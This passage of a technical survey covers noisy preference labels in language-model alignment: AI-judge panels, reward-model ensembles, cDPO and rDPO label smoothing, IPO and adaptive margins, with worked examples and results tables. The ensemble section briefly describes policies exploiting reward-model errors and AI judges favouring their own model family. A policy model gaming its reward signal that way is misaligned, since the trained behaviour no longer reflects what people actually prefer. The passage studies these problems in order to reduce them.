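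Shared errors can cause this method to rate weak judges as more accurate than a good one. Suppose the two weak judges make many of the same mistakes and agree with each other on 84% of pairs instead of 52%. The accuracies that best fit the votes are then 91% for each weak judge and 60% for the good one. The method would side with the weak judges with high confidence whenever they agree.

Kohli compared the method with simpler rules on the nine-judge panel. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the inference sets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) and the RewardBench pairs.

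| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted if judges erred independently | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighting votes by measured accuracy could hardly have helped on MNLI. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so five of the weakest would still outweigh four of the strongest, and the weights could do little more than break ties. Weighting helps more when judges differ greatly in accuracy, as a mixed crowd of annotators might.

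In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested ways to combine ratings of summaries, chat responses and translations from panels of five language models, drawn from a pool of ten. With all 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.543 for a plain average to 0.561. With only 50 summaries, it did slightly worse than the average (0.514 against 0.518), because on a five-point scale it must estimate 20 probabilities per judge. Ahn's own method uses the order of the rating scale to reduce this to five numbers per judge, and it reached 0.568 with all the summaries and 0.545 with 50. For a choice between two options, both methods need two numbers per judge, and Ahn proves that neither has an advantage. A preference dataset with tens of thousands of pairs is also large enough to estimate them well. Errors that judges share are the more serious limit, since both methods assume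 there are none.

### Panels against single judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) popularized the case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets, with a Cohen's κ of 0.763 against 0.627 on the first. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to the ranking from human votes, and it cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

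Much of the gap on that first dataset came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its κ rose from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone scored 0.749, almost as high as the panel, and beat the panel on another of the three datasets. The experiment is good evidence that three cheap models can replace one expensive model, but it shows only a small benefit from voting itself.

In Kohli's later comparison, the best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets and practically tied with it on MNLI. Removing one judge improved MNLI accuracy in six of nine cases. But a developer needs some verified pairs to know which judge is best, and agreement with the other judges is not a reliable substitute. When Ahn used only the judge that agreed most with the rest, it beat the plain average on the summaries but did worse on the chat responses and translations.

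Verified labels can also help choose the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and allowed at most two substitutions. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more diverse. These swaps replaced models ranked first to sixth with models ranked 15th or lower, because several of the top models' votes were redundant. The accuracy gains are small for a search over thousands of possible panels, and may be partly due to chance.

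A panel's membership can also favour particular responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, four families of open models judged each other's responses, and a response received 6.7 points more support from a judge of its own family than from the others. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers as right or wrong, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. These biases matter most when the two responses in a pair come from different models. If the policy wrote both, a judge's preference for its own family should affect them about equally.

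### Abstaining when the panel splits

A developer can keep only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this rule to database queries written by language models, accepting a query only if every judge does. For preference labels, the rule discards more data but leaves better labels.

The improvement is much smaller than independent votes would give. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous questions instead of 9.1%. A sample of the labels therefore still needs to be checked by hand, even when all nine AI judges agree.

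Individual judges can also abstain. *Who Judges Matters* counted a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed when the responses swapped places, which happened on 55.4% of comparisons. This removes votes based purely on position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

Abstention removes hard pairs along with bad labels, and stronger policies may still be able to learn from the hard pairs. It can also miss real disagreements between people. Majority votes hide minority views, as Zhang and colleagues found with human annotators, and a panel of similar models may be unanimous on a question that divides people.

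### Better labels and better trained models

Most research on panels measures how well their labels agree with people or with reference answers. Far fewer studies train a model on those labels. A good comparison would train two otherwise identical policies, one on labels from a panel and the other on labels from the panel's best single judge.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an experiment that added unverified pairs to a small trusted dataset and trained a reward model after each of several kinds of filtering. Filtering with a group of language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the trusted data alone, which could be chance. Giving those models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Filtering by human annotators raised the score by 2.3 points over the trusted data alone. The experiment did not include a single judge for comparison, so it cannot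 show what voting contributed, but the group's labels evidently helped little without human examples.

The evidence for weighting human annotators is better. *RE-PO* estimates annotators' reliability with a method that resembles Dawid–Skene. With these reliability scores, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% under ordinary DPO to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. MultiPref's 227 annotators probably differed more in care and taste than nine leading language models do, and probably shared fewer errors.

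Goel and colleagues tested whether it helps to learn from a model that makes different mistakes. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, surpassing that of the smaller models that labelled the data. The larger models gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the smaller models' errors. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. These were classification tasks with one labeller each, but the result supports using judges that differ from the policy's base model.

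Voting may also be an inefficient use of a labelling budget. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule for random errors, a judge with 75% accuracy needs to label 4 times as many pairs as a perfect judge. A majority vote of three such judges, if their errors are independent, reduces this to 2.1 times as many. Each pair is then worth 1.9 single-labelled pairs but costs three times as much to judge. If new pairs are cheap, it is better to label three times as many pairs once each. Voting makes more sense when the pairs are fixed, for example when a developer relabels an existing dataset.

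Voting may also improve the labels without making the model much better. It mainly removes the judges' independent errors, which would average out over a large dataset anyway, and leaves the errors they share.

### Several reward models as the training signal

Developers can also keep several reward models for reinforcement learning and combine their scores for each response the policy writes. Training rewards high-scoring responses, so the policy tends to find those that a reward model overrates. Different reward models may overrate different responses, so when they disagree about a response, at least one of them may be overrating it.

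Suppose three models score one response 4, 4 and −0.5 and another 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The first response has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0. The second has the higher worst-case score, 1.9 to −0.5, and the higher average minus one standard deviation, 1.9 to 0.4. Choosing by either of these cautious rules gives up some possible reward to avoid a response that one model scored low.

Coste and colleagues tested ways of combining scores from several reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), including with 25% of the preference labels flipped. Policies exploited reward model errors less when trained against the lowest score in the ensemble, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in 2023 that ensembles helped, but not against shared biases such as a preference for lists, since taking the lowest score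 doesn't protect against an error that every model makes.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clarifies what the penalty assumes. It supposes that the weights on a set of ratings may be wrong by a limited amount, for instance because the raters do not represent all users. If that amount is small enough, the lowest average that any permitted reweighting can produce is the ordinary average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A larger multiple therefore guards against a less representative set of raters. *DARC* uses this idea to choose among finished responses, without retraining the policy, and reports less disagreement over the chosen responses with competitive average quality.

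Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, brought several reward models into DPO-style training. Their basic method replaces each label with the score gap from a reward model. If t is that model's gap for two responses and g is the policy's own gap, the loss is

distillation loss = (t − g)²

The loss is lowest at g = t, so the policy has a finite target, unlike in ordinary DPO. If the reward model ranks a mislabelled pair correctly, the policy also learns the correct order. The developer can compute all the targets once before training, and the reward model can be a different size from the policy.

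The result still depends on the reward model being right. Fisch and colleagues therefore also train against a family of plausible reward models, maximising the policy's improvement over the reference policy under whichever model rates that improvement lowest. They show that this pessimistic objective is equivalent to the distillation loss with an added KL penalty. If four of five reward models score longer answers higher and the fifth does not, the objective does little to encourage longer answers.

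In their experiments, distillation performed about as well as existing methods when the preference data were unbiased. When the data were biased, it outperformed DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which was designed to be more robust than DPO. The pessimistic version did particularly well. The approach assumes that at least one reward model in the family reflects the true preferences reasonably well. Training several models on the same biased labels may not produce such a model, so a developer who suspects a bias towards length should include a reward model trained to resist it.

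## Label smoothing with one noise rate for all pairs

Voting on labels requires several trained models, or several calls to AI judges for every pair. An alternative that adds almost no computation is to assume that every label in the dataset is wrong with the same probability ε and to change only the loss. The only new number to choose is ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both make this assumption, but cDPO makes the model less confident than ordinary DPO would, while rDPO makes it more confident.

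### Smoothing the target

In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model gives probability σ(g) to the recorded label, where g is the score gap. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of seeing that label becomes

(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)

The obvious loss is the negative logarithm of this expression. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a simpler one in a 2023 note, which averages two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average:

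cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g)

This is ordinary label smoothing, with a target of 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is never lower than the obvious loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Developers can often turn on label smoothing with one setting. For example, PyTorch's *DPOLoss* has a label-smoothing option that is off by default.

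The derivative of the cDPO loss with respect to g is −(σ(−g) − ε), so each pair pushes its own gap upward with weight σ(−g) − ε. The weight reaches zero at

g = log((1 − ε)/ε)

This gap is 2.9 for ε = 0.05, 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. Beyond it the weight turns negative and training on the pair shrinks the gap, so cDPO has a finite stopping point, which DPO lacks. That point is still far from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2.2 means training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

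Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether training stops at the predicted gap. They added label smoothing to SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They measured the gap before multiplying by β. On that scale, the formula predicts gaps of 46 for ε = 0.01 and 14 for ε = 0.2, but the final gaps were 1,605 and 341. Larger values of ε gave smaller gaps, as predicted, but every gap was more than 20 times too large. The paper attributes this to pairs sharing the same parameters, so that training on one pair also changes the gaps of others. Accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% across all values of ε, so the size of the gap seems to have had little effect on it.

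### Correcting for the flips

Chowdhury and colleagues instead wanted a loss that can be calculated from the noisy labels but whose average over the label flips equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

Write L(true) for the DPO loss on a pair with its true label and L(reversed) for the loss with the label reversed. Suppose the new loss is a times the DPO loss on the recorded label plus b times the DPO loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is the true one, and with probability ε it is the reversed one, so the average is

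[(1 − ε)a + εb] · L(true) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] · L(reversed)

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), and therefore

rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(g) + ε log σ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

For a pair with a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the DPO loss is 0.127 with the true label and 2.127 with the reversed one. The rDPO loss is −0.540 if the recorded label is right and 2.794 if it is wrong. Its average over label flips is 0.8 · (−0.540) + 0.2 · 2.794 ≈ 0.127, which is the DPO loss with the true label.

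The corrected loss is right on average but can be far off on any one pair. Its standard deviation over the flips is |g| · √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.67 times the gap at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times the gap at ε = 0.4. A developer therefore needs more data to benefit from the correction.

The cDPO and rDPO losses differ mainly in a sign and a denominator, and people mix them up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a formula for rDPO with a plus sign between the two terms and no denominator, which is the cDPO loss. Published results for "rDPO" may therefore come from either loss, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing them.

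### Two corrections in opposite directions

Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the gap, because −log σ(−g) = −log σ(g) + g. Both losses then reduce to the DPO loss plus a term proportional to g:

cDPO loss = −log σ(g) + εg

rDPO loss = −log σ(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε)

So cDPO charges the model for a large gap and rDPO pays it for one. In the gradient, cDPO subtracts ε from every pair's weight and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2 the weights are:

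| Score gap | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

rDPO raises the weight of a label that the model contradicts from 0.88 to 1.21, but it raises the weight of the correct labels by the same amount, and there are more of them. For example, a model might have correctly learnt that A beats B by 2 in five similar pairs, one of which has a flipped label. Under DPO, the four correct labels push the gap up by 4 · 0.12 = 0.48 and the flipped one pushes it down by 0.88, so the gap shrinks. Under rDPO, the net push is 4 · 0.45 − 1.21 = 0.60 upward, which is what five correct labels would give under DPO. Under cDPO, all five labels push the gap down, by 1.00 in total.

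With plenty of similar pairs, these pushes settle at a fixed probability. If a share q of the recorded labels favours A, the three losses lead to these probabilities that A is better:

- DPO: q
- cDPO: q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε
- rDPO: (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO adjusts the labels with the same formula that describes random flips, so using it on noisy labels amounts to adding the noise a second time. For example, if 95% of clean labels favor one response, flipping 20% of labels at random lowers that share to 77%. DPO fits the 77%, cDPO lowers it to 66%, and rDPO restores the 95%. If flips are the only problem and data are plentiful, cDPO therefore moves the model's probabilities in the wrong direction.

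The loss that cDPO replaced would also have restored the 95%. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average value differs from the clean loss, but with ample data its minimum is in the same place as rDPO's. It also behaves better on single pairs. At ε = 0.2 it gives a pair a weight of 0.30 at a gap of 0, 0.23 at −2 and only 0.05 at −4, so labels that strongly conflict with the model's ranking have little effect on training.

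Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, had already worked out the relation between smoothing and correction for ordinary classifiers. They proved that, for flips that are equally likely in both directions, the correction is label smoothing with a negative rate. Putting −ε/(1 − 2ε) in place of ε in the cDPO loss does give the rDPO loss, and at ε = 0.2 the target for the chosen response becomes 1.33. They also derived a rule for choosing between the two. If smoothing at rate s works best on clean labels, the best rate on labels with flip rate ε is

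(s − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

This rate is positive only if ε is smaller than s. A model that does best with s = 0.05 on clean labels should therefore get a negative rate of −0.25 once 20% of the labels flip, because the flips already smooth the labels and more smoothing moves the model further from the true preferences.

There is some evidence of this in preference training. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained Qwen3-8B with plain DPO on mathematics problems. The final gap (again before multiplying by β) was 1,041 with clean labels, and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. The formula for cDPO's stopping point also gives the gap at which DPO should settle when labels are flipped, but the measured gaps were about four times as large.

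For any ε below one half, none of these losses changes which response the model ranks higher, provided it has enough data and can fit the shares, because all three probabilities are above one half exactly when q is. These losses can therefore improve a reward model's accuracy only when data are limited or the model overfits. For a policy, the size of the gap also determines how far it moves from the reference policy. But with β = 0.1, even cDPO's 66% makes the policy choose A over B 99.9% of the time, if the reference policy was equally likely to write either. A developer who wants larger changes to the policy can also lower β. For close pairs, 20% flips shrink the fitted gap to about 60% of its size, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06 would make up for most of that.

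### A single label on a single pair

Real preference data have roughly one label per pair, and a large model can learn each pair individually, so neither loss corrects a flipped label. Under cDPO with ε = 0.2, the weight on the flipped pair stays positive until its gap reaches 1.4. The model then ranks the two responses in the wrong order with 80% confidence, whereas DPO would have pushed that confidence close to 100%. The less confident mistake probably does less damage to similar prompts.

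rDPO makes this problem worse. As g grows, −log σ(g) approaches zero while −εg/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2 it is about −10 at a gap of 30 and −100 at a gap of 300. The weight never drops below 0.33, and the model gains from widening the gap for ever, on flipped and correct pairs alike. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) explains the same behaviour in classifiers. A negative smoothing rate can set a target outside the range from 0 to 1, no probability can reach it, and the loss has no minimum.

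rDPO should therefore help while a model is still learning what many pairs have in common, and do harm once it starts to fit them individually. Timing matters for the classifiers too. Wei and colleagues found that training first with the ordinary loss and then switching to a negative rate worked much better than they would otherwise have managed on harder image datasets. By the time of the switch, the network has fitted mainly the clean examples, so the extra confidence goes mostly to patterns that are correct.

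### The error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO approaches the best achievable policy as data grow. The shortfall in average true reward is, with high probability, at most of order

√κ/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of trained parameters. The number κ measures how well the starting policy's responses cover the features that matter, and is large if they cover some of them poorly. The number γ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have over the range of possible gaps.

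Label flips affect the result only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a 20% flip rate and 5 at 40%. Making up for them therefore takes the same number of extra pairs as in the simple averaging argument.

The proof needs quite strong assumptions:

- The Bradley–Terry model describes the true preferences.
- Every label flips independently at the same rate, which is below one half and known to the developer.
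- The policy is log-linear, which in a language model would mean training only the last layer on top of fixed features.
- The starting policy's responses vary along every feature direction, and so do the sampled pairs.

For full neural networks, the bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not go to zero as the amount of data grows. The constants are also very loose. If the largest possible gap is 10, γ is about 0.000045, which multiplies the bound by 22,000. The bound is useful for understanding how the error scales with ε and n, but it gives little indication of the error's size in practice. It also does not show that plain DPO does worse on the same labels, because it is only an upper bound on rDPO's error.

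Of this method's assumptions, a single noise rate for all pairs is the most likely to fail with real annotators. Xu and colleagues rejected that assumption in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Other methods set the amount of smoothing separately for each pair.

### The original experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested policies on continuing film reviews. They took the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large write four continuations of each, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, with more positive reviews scoring higher. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Then they flipped each label with probability 0.4. The table gives the trained policies' average true reward.

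| Method | Clean labels, plain loss | 40% flipped, plain loss | 40% flipped, smoothed | 40% flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, after 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction recovers all of the reward lost to flipped labels under DPO and most of that lost under PPO. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but smoothing lowered the reward under DPO and raised it under PPO.

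The DPO results fall in roughly the order the formulas predict. With 60% of the labels correct, the gap on a clear pair should settle at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, under DPO and at 0.08 under cDPO, while under rDPO it has no limit. With β = 0.1, these gaps multiply the odds of the better review by 58 under DPO but by only 2.2 under cDPO, so a policy trained with cDPO would hardly change. A lower β would probably have narrowed the differences between the methods.

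This test suits rDPO because the flips were uniform, Chowdhury and colleagues knew their rate, and the training was short. The model trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, so it had little time to memorise individual pairs. At ε = 0.4 the rDPO weight also runs only from 2 to 3, so the loss treats nearly all pairs alike. If that made the model degenerate, as Rafailov and colleagues feared, a sentiment score might not reveal it, because a repetitive review can still be positive.

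The differences among the weaker methods are also hard to interpret. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, swings larger than its final lead of 0.05 over cDPO. The published standard deviations measure the spread across reviews, not across repeated training runs. rDPO stayed at 0.99 at every checkpoint, which makes its result more convincing.

The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without added noise. The flip rate in this data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with rDPO. The value 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and they used it for cDPO too. They then measured how much training improved the win rate over the starting policy, where the win rate is how often a judge preferred the policy's response to the chosen response in the dataset. For GPT-2 Large, with Llama-2-13B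 as the judge, the improvement was 22.2% with DPO, 18.3% with cDPO and 24.3% with rDPO. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO.

The order is the same as in the IMDb test, and it held for two policies and two judges. But the gains over DPO are modest and have no error bars, and ε was tuned only for rDPO. A smaller ε would have brought cDPO closer to DPO, which beat it both times. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane later found that cDPO scored about one point below DPO on an instruction-following test, with five training runs for each method.

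### Choosing the flip rate

Annotator agreement, the most obvious source for the noise rate ε, usually gives a value that is too high. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement on close pairs, so ε should count only the label flips beyond that. For example, if annotators disagree only on pairs whose responses are equally good, ε is 0.

The result on Anthropic's data fits this. The data's 63% agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 25%, but an ε of 0.1 worked best. That was the lowest value tried, so the best ε may be lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation noise, which is a reasonable range to search.

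Trying several noise rates and comparing the trained models is safer than relying on an estimate. A small set of carefully checked pairs is the best basis for the comparison, but accuracy on ordinary noisy pairs also works if the flips are uniform. With a flip rate of ε, a model that is right on a share a of clean pairs scores ε + (1 − 2ε)a on noisy ones, so the better model still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. At a 20% flip rate, an improvement from 70% to 75% becomes one from 62% to 65%, which is hard to detect with a thousand test pairs. The loss on noisy held-out pairs is a bad guide because it is lowest for a model whose predicted probabilities match the noisy labels. Uncorrected DPO would therefore have a lower loss than rDPO even when rDPO's correction is exactly right.

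A wrong guess of the flip rate does more harm with rDPO than with cDPO, and an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1 and 95% of clean labels would favour A, so that 86% of the recorded labels do. The table shows the resulting probability for A under each method.

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
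| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.10, so no finite gap |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.40, so no finite gap |

With cDPO, a larger ε steadily lowers the model's confidence. With rDPO, setting ε too low leaves part of the noise uncorrected, but setting it too high can push the target probability above 1. Training then widens the gap without limit, even with many labels for every kind of pair.

Wei and colleagues had the same problem on a small two-class dataset called Waveform. Training on clean labels gave an average loss of 0.18. With 10% of the labels flipped, correcting for 10% flips gave 0.20, but correcting for 30% gave −61,893. Correcting clean labels as though 10% had been flipped gave −37. A training loss far below zero is therefore a warning that ε is too high or that the model has begun to memorise pairs.

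Accuracy can fall much less than those losses suggest. On another small dataset, Splice, a strong negative rate raised accuracy from 80.6% to 83.0% when 40% of labels were flipped, and lowered it from 97.6% to 94.6% when none were. With preference pairs, it seems sensible to start with a rate at or below 0.1 and raise it only if held-out accuracy improves.

### IPO as another way to stop the gap

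Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to prevent infinite gaps, needs no estimate of the flip rate. It replaces the logarithm with a squared error. If its regularisation strength τ takes the place of β in the score gap, the loss for one pair is proportional to

IPO loss = (g − 1/2)²

Every pair therefore has a target gap of 1/2, much lower than cDPO's stopping point at the usual settings. cDPO would stop at the same gap only with ε = 0.38. The developer uses τ to control how far the policy moves, because the target for the log-ratio before scaling by τ is 1/(2τ), or 5 when τ = 0.1.

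Azar and colleagues tested IPO on tiny problems without a language model. In one, a policy chose among three responses, and the data contained a single comparison of each pair. DPO ended up always choosing the response that had won both of its comparisons, however large τ was. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane have since confirmed on language models that IPO's gap settles at the value given by the formula. With τ = 0.1, IPO's gap stayed near 5 on six further models, while DPO's reached 204 to 629. IPO's stopping point therefore predicts what happens in real training much better than cDPO's does.

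If a share q of labels favours A, the average IPO loss is lowest at g = q − 1/2, and uniform flips multiply this gap by 1 − 2ε for every pair. The effect is the same as setting τ too high, so the developer can undo it by multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also applies to IPO. Applying it gives the same loss with a larger target, 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), and unlike rDPO, this loss still has a minimum.

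In the IMDb test, IPO reached an average reward of only 0.82 with 40% of labels flipped, slightly below cDPO. Its average target had shrunk from 0.5 with clean labels to 0.1, and a smaller τ might have offset much of that reduction.

IPO is less suitable when some pairs are much clearer than others. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that a uniform target strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true gap is below 1/2 and weakens it on pairs whose true gap is above 1/2. IPO would train both the ambiguous pair about a running routine and the clear pair about a singer's address towards the same gap.

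## Margins that demand a larger score gap for stronger preferences

Unlike IPO's single target gap, a margin can differ from pair to pair. It is an amount μ that the developer subtracts from the score gap g inside the loss:

margin loss = −log σ(g − μ)

An adaptive margin μ is large when one response is clearly better and small when the two are close in quality. The reward model must then leave a much larger score gap between a refusal to reveal a singer's address and a reply that reveals it than between two similar questions about running.

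### More pressure, but no stopping point

Each pair pushes its gap upward with weight σ(μ − g), where ordinary training uses σ(−g). For a pair with a gap of 1, the margin has this effect:

| Margin μ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

With a margin of 3, a pair that the model orders correctly by a score gap of 1 gets the same weight in training as a pair it has backwards by 2 would get without a margin. In DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise by a further factor of about 22,000 before the pair's weight falls to the level it would have had without the margin.

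It is easy to confuse a margin with a soft label, since both can encode the strength of a preference. Suppose the true gap of a pair is 3. A developer could use 3 as the margin or σ(3) = 0.95 as the soft label, and the weights would be:

| Score gap | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
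| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

A margin only delays the point at which the weight fades. The weight never reaches zero or changes sign, so a single hard label still pushes the score gap toward infinity, whereas a soft label sets a finite gap at which the push stops.

Margins also make the model more confident where labels conflict. If 90% of the labels on a group of similar pairs are right, the score gap settles at 2.2 in ordinary training, 3.1 with a margin of 1 on every pair, and 5.1 with a margin of 3. A gap of 5.1 corresponds to 99.4% confidence in an ordering that 90% of the labels support. rDPO also raises confidence in such cases, whereas cDPO lowers it.

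The usual argument for margins comes from classification, where models that separate the training examples widely tend to make fewer errors on new ones. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, prove a version for reward models that are linear in fixed features. With high probability, the error rate on new pairs is at most a multiple of the training loss, plus a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows, plus

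(2ΛR/n) · √(Σᵢ 1/μᵢ²)

where n is the number of pairs, and Λ and R limit the size of the model's weights and of the features. Larger margins shrink this term but raise the training loss, so the bound favours them only where the model can actually achieve them. A few pairs with margins close to zero can dominate the sum. Chittepu and colleagues treat the result as intuition, since their own training method breaks several of its assumptions. Given Razin and colleagues' result, wider gaps may also speed up reinforcement learning.

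### Ratings and score differences as margins

Meta used margins in 2023 for the reward models behind Llama 2. Its annotators chose the better response and graded how much better it was. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, list the four grades as significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Meta gave each grade a fixed margin and tried two sets of values, the larger being 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margins made the helpfulness reward model more accurate mainly on pairs with a clear difference. The larger set improved accuracy further on those pairs but lost some accuracy on similar ones. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which Meta's developers flagged as a possible problem for PPO.

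Amini and colleagues applied the idea to DPO, where they call the margin an offset. They justify it using the known result that the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each score and picking the response with the higher total. Under the same noise, σ(g − μ) is the probability that the chosen response wins by more than μ, so training with the offset maximises that probability.

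Their offset is μ = α · f(difference in quality scores), where f is an increasing function and α sets its strength. In the main experiments, α = 1 and f is the logarithm. The logarithm is negative for differences below 1, so a difference of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.3. At a gap of zero, where DPO starts, the weight of a pair with quality difference d becomes

σ(log d) = d/(1 + d)

instead of 0.5. This is 0.09 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. The method therefore plays down near-ties much more than it plays up clear preferences.

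This matters for the first experiment, in which Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Their sentiment classifier gave negative reviews scores below 0.5 and positive ones scores above 1.5, so two reviews with the same sentiment got a negative offset, and no pair got an offset above log 2 = 0.69. They trained on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs with many values of β, and plotted each policy's positivity against its KL divergence from the starting policy. Policies trained with the offset made up all of the Pareto front (the policies that no other policy beat on both measures) for the smallest and largest datasets, and 66% of it for the middle one.

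In a second test, with GPT-Neo and 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs the two methods were much closer, and the offset version accounted for 57% of the points on the Pareto front.

The gains were smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, where people rated quality on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, and the offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 prompts the standard error is about five points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors above 50%. Any two different scores on this scale were probably at least one point apart, which would rule out negative offsets. The larger gains in the other two tasks may therefore have come from giving near-ties less weight.

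Another comparison on film reviews fits this explanation. Amini and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the plain score difference, which makes every offset positive. This still did better than DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of around 1 to reach an average reward of about 0.8, compared with 0.4 when using the logarithm. A larger α likewise raised both the reward and the KL divergence. None of these experiments tests label noise directly, and in the film review and toxicity tasks the classifier that set the labels also defined the true reward.

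### When the label is wrong

A positive margin increases the gradient weight of a mislabelled pair, while a negative margin reduces it. If the model has correctly learnt the opposite order and the score gap is −2, the weight is 0.88 without a margin, 0.99 with a margin of 3 and 0.27 with a margin of −3.

A margin based on the annotator's own rating can only increase the required score gap. Because the same person picks the response and rates the strength of the preference, a confident mistake gets the largest margin. A margin from a separate model can also be negative, which weakens the label when that model scores the rejected response higher.

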